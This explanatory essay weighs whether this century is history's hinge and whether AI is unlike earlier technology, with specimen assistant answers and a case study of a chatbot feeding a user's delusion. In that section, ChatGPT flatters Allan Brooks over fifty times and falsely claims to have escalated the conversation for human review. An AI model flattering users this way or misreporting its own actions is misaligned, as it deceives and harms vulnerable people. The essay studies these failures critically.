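| Claim about this century | Prior | Probability after a ratio of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most influential | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
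| In the top 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| In the top 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| In the top 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 92% |

The probabilities in the lower rows are somewhat too high, since a century ranked 900th might not look much like a hinge to people living in it. But even on the sceptic's prior, evidence that leaves a 1% chance that this century is the most influential can make it about as likely as not that it ranks in the top hundredth.

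MacAskill resisted this retreat, arguing that if some later time is even more influential, an altruist should save her money for it. That works only if she can pass the money on to that time. *Some initial thoughts* considers a donor who can pass resources on for a thousand years and wants to find the best 20-year period for spending them. Her prior probability of living in that period is 1 in 50, which is low, but ordinary evidence could easily overcome it. Shulman added that spending has diminishing returns. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, a period ten times as influential should get ten times the money, which still leaves some to spend now.

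Most practical decisions don't require even that much. Suppose a $1 million project would cut the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by 1 in 100,000. It would save 100 lives on average, at $10,000 each. Whether it is worthwhile depends on those numbers and on what else the money could do, not on what happens in the year 9000. MacAskill conceded something similar in 2019. He thought it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into the work that would be best if now were the hinge, even if the chance of that was only 0.1%.

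Whether this is the most influential time in history does matter for the Bostrom and Yudkowsky story, which implies that it is. It also matters to a foundation that could save its money for centuries. An assistant should therefore give separate estimates for the claim that this is the most influential time and the claim that it is a very influential one.

### A specimen answer

Suppose a user writes, "Do you think we're living through the moment that decides how everything turns out? Be honest."

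> This probably isn't the one moment that decides everything, but I think this century is likely to be one of the more important ones. William MacAskill argued in 2019 that being alive at the most influential time in a very long future would be an extraordinary coincidence. Toby Ord replied that extinction, or a group fixing its values for good, can happen only once, so it's more likely to come early. MacAskill now takes the idea more seriously, largely because of AI. The answer depends a lot on whether technology could cause extinction or let a group fix its values permanently in the next few decades, and I think it could. My rough guess is a 1 in 10 chance that this is the most influential century ever, and better than even that it's in the top few percent. Someone with the same facts could reasonably give a much lower number for the first. You don't need to settle this to do something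 useful about pandemics or AI. If you're asking because of a decision of your own, like whether to have children, I'd like to hear about it, because that should depend much more on your life than on where this century ranks.

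## Is AI unlike any earlier technology?

Much of the case for calling this century a hinge of history depends on AI. Users tend to ask a simpler question: "Is AI really different from electricity and the internet and all that, or is it hype?" A third possibility is that AI will matter as much as electricity did, changing almost everyone's life while still resembling something that had happened before. An assistant that accepts the user's two options is likely to either dismiss AI or exaggerate its importance.

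### Three classes of earlier cases

Sceptics usually compare AI with other technologies whose makers promised a revolution. AI has its own history of such promises, though it is shorter than people tend to think. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* cites a review that put the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which were programs for narrow commercial jobs. So "they've been saying this since the fifties" describes one long episode of overconfidence about human-level AI, which is weak evidence of how often such predictions fail.

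An economist might prefer to compare AI with general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and make other inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Because this group includes only technologies that succeeded, we can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to join them, but we can use it to see how such technologies succeed. American factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

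The most dramatic class is jumps in economic growth, of which there have been perhaps two, the start of farming about 10,000 years ago and the industrial revolution. Two jumps in 100 centuries gives a base rate of about 2% a century. But Karnofsky points out that growth has mostly accelerated over the long run, and that the world economy grew more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. In one model that extends this trend, "explosive" growth of more than 30% a year starts between 2043 and 2065. At 30% a year the economy doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3%. Karnofsky doesn't put much weight on the projection, since growth has been fairly steady for 200 years. Still, extending the trend makes another jump close to certain, while counting past jumps gives a chance of only about 2% a century.

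*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of expert surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things. According to AIgazine, the panel in 2025 gave AI a 63% chance of being at least a technology of the century by 2040, including a 32% chance of being a technology of the millennium. That leaves 31% for the century but not the millennium, and 37% for something smaller. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey that asked about AI's impact by 2040 again, so an assistant should look up the newest figures before quoting any.

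### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, looked for a starting point that doesn't require choosing which earlier technologies to compare AI with. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much effort had gone into it, and that no one had succeeded yet.

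The method is a relative of Laplace's rule, which Toby Ord used in the hinge of history debate. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, it treats the work as a sequence of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. The forecaster chooses a starting date, by default 1956, and a chance of success on the first trial. Each failure then lowers the estimate for the next trial. In the simplest version, after n failures:

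chance on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

Here p is the chance on the first trial. If p is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. If p is 1/300 and each year is one trial, 65 failures from 1956 to 2020 reduce the chance for 2021 to 1 in 365. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1/p − 1), so for the 16 years to 2036:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 |
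| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Counting years probably understates the chance, because far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. In an invented example where the next 16 years contained as much effort as the previous 65, they would count as 65 trials instead of 16, and the 4% in the table would become 15%. Davidson therefore also counted trials by researchers' time and by computing power.

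Davidson's final estimates were low but far from negligible. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published them, compared them with his own higher estimates for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to move from Davidson's estimate to Karnofsky's.

| By | Davidson's best guess | Davidson's range | Karnofsky | Ratio needed |
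| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | 8% | 1% to 18% | more than 10% | about 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 3% to 25% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 5% to 35% | about 67% | about 8 |

Ordinary evidence can supply a ratio of eight, though not the thousands needed to rank this century first in history.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" with a sensible probability has no clear meaning. The first table partly supports this objection, since the answer varies thirteenfold with a number that nobody can measure. The method still supports a more modest conclusion, which is that a few decades of failure are poor evidence that success is centuries away. Someone who knew nothing else about AI therefore shouldn't have been confident in 2021 that it would stay an ordinary technology.

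Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do, and they have done a great deal since 2021, so the estimates are out of date. An assistant that quotes 8% by 2036 as a current forecast is ignoring all of that evidence.

### The case that AI will spread like electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known defence of the middle possibility in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

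Narayanan has since applied the argument to a chart that Anthropic published in September 2026. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The share at the chart's top level of automation was still zero. Some readers took the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Narayanan replied that they were skipping several steps. AI can do a task within a process that isn't fully automated, and a company can automate a whole process without making faster progress.

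He uses programming as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need programmers. These companies release software moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects research to go the same way. People will hand AI whatever they can specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify.

How much AI speeds up a job depends on how much of the work is left to people. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go faster by a factor of 1 divided by the people's share. With 74% left to people, the factor is about 1.35. With 10% left it is 10, and with nothing left there is no limit. This formula is too simple, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and it can run experiments that nobody would have had time for. But it shows that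 the disagreement is about the human share. As long as some of that share remains, someone can accept every number on Anthropic's chart and still expect change like that brought by electricity.

Narayanan also worries about what he calls the production-progress paradox: individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If everyone uses similar models, their ideas may become more alike, which would worsen the paradox. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the AI companies.

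He makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its own successor without people. That could break the balance that keeps people in control, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power. He is therefore partly predicting that people will remain in the process and partly arguing that they should.

### The case that it differs

The case that AI is unlike any earlier technology starts with the possibility that it could improve itself, which electricity, for example, cannot do. The mathematician I. J. Good set out this argument in 1965, and Salvaggio (2026) quotes him in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines, which would design better ones still.

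Earlier technologies had weaker feedback loops. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. The argument that AI is different therefore depends on how strong its loop is. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further r%. If r is 0.2, the first 1% eventually becomes 1.25%, because 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on adds up to 1.25. If r is 0.9, it becomes 10%. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

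Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts r between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simplified version. He argued, among other things, that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas and that no acceleration was visible. New evidence on whether progress was accelerating appeared about six weeks later.

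METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Salvaggio attributes 80% of the extra speed to AI. If so, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

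That weakens Naam's point about acceleration but doesn't refute his estimate of the loop. The doubled pace shows how much AI helps now. An explosion would require each improvement to increase that help faster than research gets harder. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

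### What AI could do by late 2026

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

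METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. At the current rate, a shift of that size equals only about four months of progress in either direction.

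A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since early 2025 has been above thirty minutes, which makes it more impressive than the earlier growth.

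AI agents have made a similar jump on freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives them real paid projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Many projects may have been just out of reach for earlier agents, so a score about 17 times as high doesn't mean the model is 17 times as capable.

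The advance in mathematics surprised people most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. They gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these questions in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

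AI models' judgement has lagged behind their skill at tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to answering someone who asks whether AI will change history. Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them directly.

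### Fast progress and lasting effects

This evidence strongly supports calling AI "unprecedented", as long as the answer says on which measure. No earlier technology solved open mathematical problems or completed two in five of a professional's freelance projects. The claim that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology is harder to support, because nobody measured earlier technologies by the length of the tasks they could complete, and a tenfold rise in task length isn't comparable to a tenfold rise in horsepower.

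It is still unclear whether AI will have an unusual effect on economic growth. Todd notes that large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared, though most forecasters didn't expect them by now. Revenue has grown faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. This suggests strong demand for AI, but electricity was also in strong demand, so revenue alone doesn't show that AI's effect on growth will be unusual.

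Test scores are even weaker evidence about who will hold power. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known set of predictions from 2021 and found that the technical ones had mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly hadn't. Nardo thinks politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so a good record of predicting technical progress is becoming less useful.

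Rapid improvement is also weaker evidence that AI is the technology of the millennium than it first appears, because it is consistent with Narayanan's account too. He expects the delays to come after AI has learned to do the tasks. If the past year's progress is only 1.5 times as likely in a world where AI is the technology of the millennium as in one where it isn't, the panel's 32% rises to about 41%. Someone who thinks AI will soon do research without people would use a much higher ratio.

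### When the forecasters' base rate went out of date

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict risks and technological change. By 2025, 38 of the 172 forecasting questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to the outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI achieved this in July 2025.

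| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results came from the same faster progress in language models, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than to four. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the four results together about a 1 in 32,000 chance by the superforecasters' estimates, compared with 1 in 500 by the experts'. This overstates how badly the superforecasters did because it treats the results as independent.

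The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Hydrogen from renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had predicted. So they weren't simply cautious about new technology, and discounting every hyped technology would have made their hydrogen forecasts more accurate but their AI forecasts less so.

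Individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend, and even the group's median showed no clear advantage over it. Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, gives a reason from his own mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. Averaging over a longer history usually makes a base rate more reliable, but here most of that history came from before the change.

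Later forecasts also often underestimated AI progress. In the expert panel's survey, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Less than a year after Murphy and colleagues published that forecast, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on a hard programming test by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

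But other forecasts were close or too high. Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that the median forecasts were mostly close, with one clear underestimate, on a cybersecurity test. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, which imagined superintelligence arriving during 2027. Progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd also found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, with progress they expected in six months taking six to eighteen.

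Forecasters can even overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she decided that this was much too low, after a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks but is close to her first guess.

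None of this shows that people who expect AI to transform the world are right. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. The record gives an assistant reason to distrust old forecasts of slow progress in AI's abilities, but it doesn't show how those abilities will affect the economy in 2040.

### The developer's interest in the answer

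An assistant answering this question is describing its own developer's product. Salvaggio connects the talk of self-improvement to Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, for which the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The belief that AI is unlike any earlier technology helps a company whose high valuation depends on future AI. But a developer may also want users to believe that its product is safe and that their jobs will survive, so the likely bias depends on what the user asks.

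A developer can pass on its views without meaning to mislead anyone. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec described the present as a "pivotal moment in history". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, calls AI potentially "one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history". It also tells Claude to be as candid about Anthropic's conduct and products as about anything else. A model could follow that instruction sincerely and still assume the company's view of AI, because it had learned that view as background fact.

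Researchers have found biases of this general kind. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked models for advice on a range of choices and found that the models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often. Proprietary models did so almost every time. They also asked models to estimate salaries for AI jobs and closely matched jobs outside AI. The models overestimated the AI salaries more, and the excess was 10 percentage points larger in proprietary models. Kran and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts that test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including bias towards the developer's own brand. They tested models from five companies and found that some favoured their makers' products.

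These studies are relevant but indirect evidence. A model that recommends a career in AI too readily may have absorbed enthusiasm from the web without any influence from its developer, and neither study covered how important AI is compared with electricity. They give reason to be suspicious of a model's answer but don't show how much to correct it.

A model could also have the opposite bias and understate AI's progress. Developers train assistants to avoid boasting and to admit their limitations, and much of the text that assistants learn from describes older, weaker systems. A model whose training data ends in 2025 will have been trained on many confident statements that AI can't do original mathematics. If it also leans towards modesty because its maker has a stake in the answer, it may talk down progress that has already happened. A reviewer would see this dismissiveness as scrupulous.

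A better response is to ask how much each piece of evidence depends on the developer's word. A chief executive's statement that AI will change everything is almost no evidence, because he would say it whether or not it were true. Anthropic's 26% deserves more weight, but the company chose the definition and used its own models to produce the ratings. METR's estimate of a doubled pace comes from outside the company, although Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version. A computer-checked proof is valid regardless of who profits from it.

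### What to disclose

Karnofsky tells readers in one sentence that three of the analyses he relies on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helps run, so they can see which parts of his argument to check elsewhere. An assistant should be similarly specific and say "Anthropic reported this score for its own model" instead of "I may be biased", so that the user knows which way to adjust.

In most conversations, it is enough for the assistant to disclose its developer's interest in one sentence and label any important number that comes from the developer. It should also mention a serious critic and explain their argument. After disclosing the conflict, it shouldn't lower its estimate to appear unbiased, because the user would then correct for a bias the assistant had already removed.

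Claude might answer the user's question like this in December 2026:

> I think AI will probably matter at least as much as electricity did, and I'd put the chance that it's in a class of its own at about 40%. Anthropic, which made me, benefits if people think AI is a big deal, so I'll stick to evidence that doesn't rely on its claims. AI has solved hundreds of important open maths problems, which few researchers expected so soon. METR, an outside evaluator, finds that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months. But AI has had no large effect on economic growth or employment so far, and electricity took decades to change how factories worked. The biggest difference from earlier technologies would be AI improving itself without people. Some researchers think that's close, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects people to remain essential, which would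 make AI more like earlier technologies. I'd raise my estimate if AI began running whole research projects without people, or if growth picked up sharply. If you're asking because of your job, I'd like to know what you do, since the answer for you could be quite different.

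## When a chatbot told a user that his discovery would change the world

Some users ask whether something of their own is historic, such as a theory they worked out in conversation with the assistant. In that case the assistant is judging a claim that it helped to make and may already have praised many times.

This happened to Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Toronto, whose case Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (New York Times, August 2025). Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for ordinary questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it about pi, and the conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Soon ChatGPT told him that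 he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

Brooks was sceptical and asked how he could be making mathematical discoveries when he hadn't finished high school. As he remembers it, ChatGPT replied that this was probably why it was great that it was "someone like you", with a unique perspective. His lack of schooling was a good reason for doubt, but ChatGPT used it to encourage him. It could have encouraged a mathematics professor in the same way by citing her expertise, so the reply was not evidence for or against the discovery.

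ChatGPT then told Brooks that his mathematics could break encryption, and he contacted government authorities in the US and Canada to warn them. He came to believe that he had found a message from aliens and that his work had made ChatGPT sentient. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. That averages about ten hours a day over roughly a month.

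### Fifty requests for a reality check

Brooks kept asking whether any of it was true. One of his questions began, "You're not just hyping me up, right". Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarise the case for psychiatrists, count over fifty times that ChatGPT reassured him the discovery was real.

The chatbot's fifty reassurances were weak evidence that the discovery was real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering model's answer is yes for 99% of people with a real discovery and 95% of people without one. One yes then has a likelihood ratio of 1.04. If the fifty answers were independent, their combined ratio would be about eight, which is still far too little to support a claim that starts at one in many thousands. They weren't independent, because the same model gave all of them in the same conversation with its earlier answers in its context, so together they were little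 more evidence than the first alone.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. He ran it through classifiers (programs that label messages automatically) that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. The agreement figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a chatbot helping someone with a recipe also agrees most of the time. The repeated affirmation of Brooks's uniqueness is harder to excuse, because few ordinary conversations require it.

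Brooks began to doubt the discovery when none of the authorities replied. He stopped believing in it after he took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that none of it was real, but then falsely told him that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for human review. ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether anyone has flagged a conversation, but Adler found its claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability. Brooks himself wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent generic replies, including advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

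Gemini more likely gave the better answer because it came to the theory fresh than because it was the more sensible model. It had not spent 300 hours of conversation helping to build the theory. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Gemini slipped in the same way when the Times journalists tested whether it could.

### How agreement compounds

The process starts with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users that a model learns from training on people's approval. Sycophancy does little harm when someone asks about a recipe.

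A long conversation strengthens the lean because a model writes each reply as a continuation of all the text so far, including its own. After a hundred pages in which a self-taught genius and his assistant make major mathematical discoveries, another page like them is a more natural continuation than a sudden retraction. The user also writes with more confidence because of the model's last reply, and the model picks up that confidence in its next one.

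In each reply, the model also treats the previous one as established. If a theory has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of being right when all the earlier ones are, the whole theory has about a 3% chance of being right (0.7¹⁰). A model that treats every earlier step as settled will judge the tenth step to be 70% likely, and so will the user. Neither needs to make a large mistake at any point. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes most cases of this kind as beginning with harmless everyday use and drifting gradually.

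Some products also carry facts about the user from one conversation to another in a memory. If the memory records that he discovered a new mathematics, opening a new chat won't give him a fresh opinion.

OpenAI had encountered the first part of this process shortly before Brooks asked about pi. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By that Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28.

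OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

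OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, since people usually like being flattered. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it released the update.

Brooks's trouble began in May, after OpenAI withdrew the bad update, so that update can't be the main explanation. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. That version may have been less flattering in a single reply but still flattering enough for the effect to compound over a month.

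### Do newer models still do it?

Researchers have since built several tests of whether chatbots feed delusions. In Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, which The Decoder described in 2025, an AI model plays a trusting, suggestible "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. A higher score means safer behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 12-turn scripted scenarios and found that every model it tested tended to perpetuate delusions.

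These tests reach the models through the developer interface (API), while Brooks used the ordinary app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, grandiose beliefs or home-made science, and ran each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app. For the app, research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand. Two people graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, escalation and pushback.

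In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Through the developer channel, GPT-4o looked nearly twice as bad as it did in the app, while GPT-5 looked slightly better. When the researchers tested the same channel two months later, the results had reversed. A published score may therefore not describe the product someone uses today, even if its name hasn't changed.

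All the users in those tests were simulated. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used chat logs, mostly of conversations with GPT-4o, from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. They replayed each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and then returned to the original text for the following message. A second AI model judged whether each reply showed a given behaviour. One of these behaviours, attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, is very close to this case.

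| Model | Replies attributing grand significance | Replies endorsing a delusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbot replies | 82% | 85% |
| Grok 4.20 | 49% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 45% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 1% |

The models of 2026 differ sevenfold in the middle column, so developers evidently have a lot of control over this behaviour. Newer models aren't always better, since Grok 4.20 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. The top row is high partly because the researchers chose passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly. For the same reason, none of the figures shows how often this happens in ordinary use. The judge was an OpenAI model that agreed only moderately well with human raters, which is a reason for some caution about GPT-5.4's lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

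The test also gives some evidence that long conversations make models behave worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of the replies where it should have, and in 41% when the researchers added 350 messages before the conversation. After they accounted for bad behaviour in the earlier replies, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points. They found no clear effect on sycophancy, the group of behaviours that includes grand significance.

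Scoring replies one at a time can also miss the problem, for example when a chatbot gives fifty polite reassurances. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that every reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone losing touch with reality.

A model can also score low without having good judgement. The small model Qwen3.5-9B attributed grand significance in only about 10% of its replies, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of the replies where it should have. Because the people in these logs had not made great discoveries, a model that belittled every idea would have scored perfectly.

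### When the discovery is real

A model that dismissed every big idea would now be wrong about some important ones. AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and by July 2026 someone working with the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. An assistant that judged claims by how grand they sound would have treated "I've disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a chatbot" the same way as Brooks's theory.

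The conjecture is about rules that move every point to a new point using only addition and multiplication. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around a point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind will undo the first. For example, the rule that moves (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and moving (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

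A rule with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place would disprove the conjecture, because such a rule cannot be undone. Suppose a user proposes the rule that moves (x, y) to (x + x², y). It sends both (0, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0), as required, but its determinant is 1 + 2x, which changes with x, so the proposal fails. Ordinary algebra software can do both calculations in seconds, and its output isn't biased toward pleasing the user.

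The real counterexample works in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Because a discovery can be very hard to make but very easy to check, the assistant doesn't have to decide whether the user seems like someone who could have made it.

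The user needs a check that could show he is wrong. Here is how three kinds of evidence compare if 1 in 10,000 people who believe they have made such a discovery are right. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot that helped says it's real | 99% | 95% | 0.01% |
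| A fresh model looks for a mistake and finds none | 90% | 5% | 0.2% |
| An exact calculation comes out right | nearly 100% | 1 in a million | 99% |

Much of the disagreement in earlier cases came from the choice of reference class, but that choice hardly matters when the check is good enough. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 ends at 99.9% after the exact calculation, and someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 still ends at 91%. The assistant and the user can therefore disagree widely about how likely the discovery was and still agree on what to do next.

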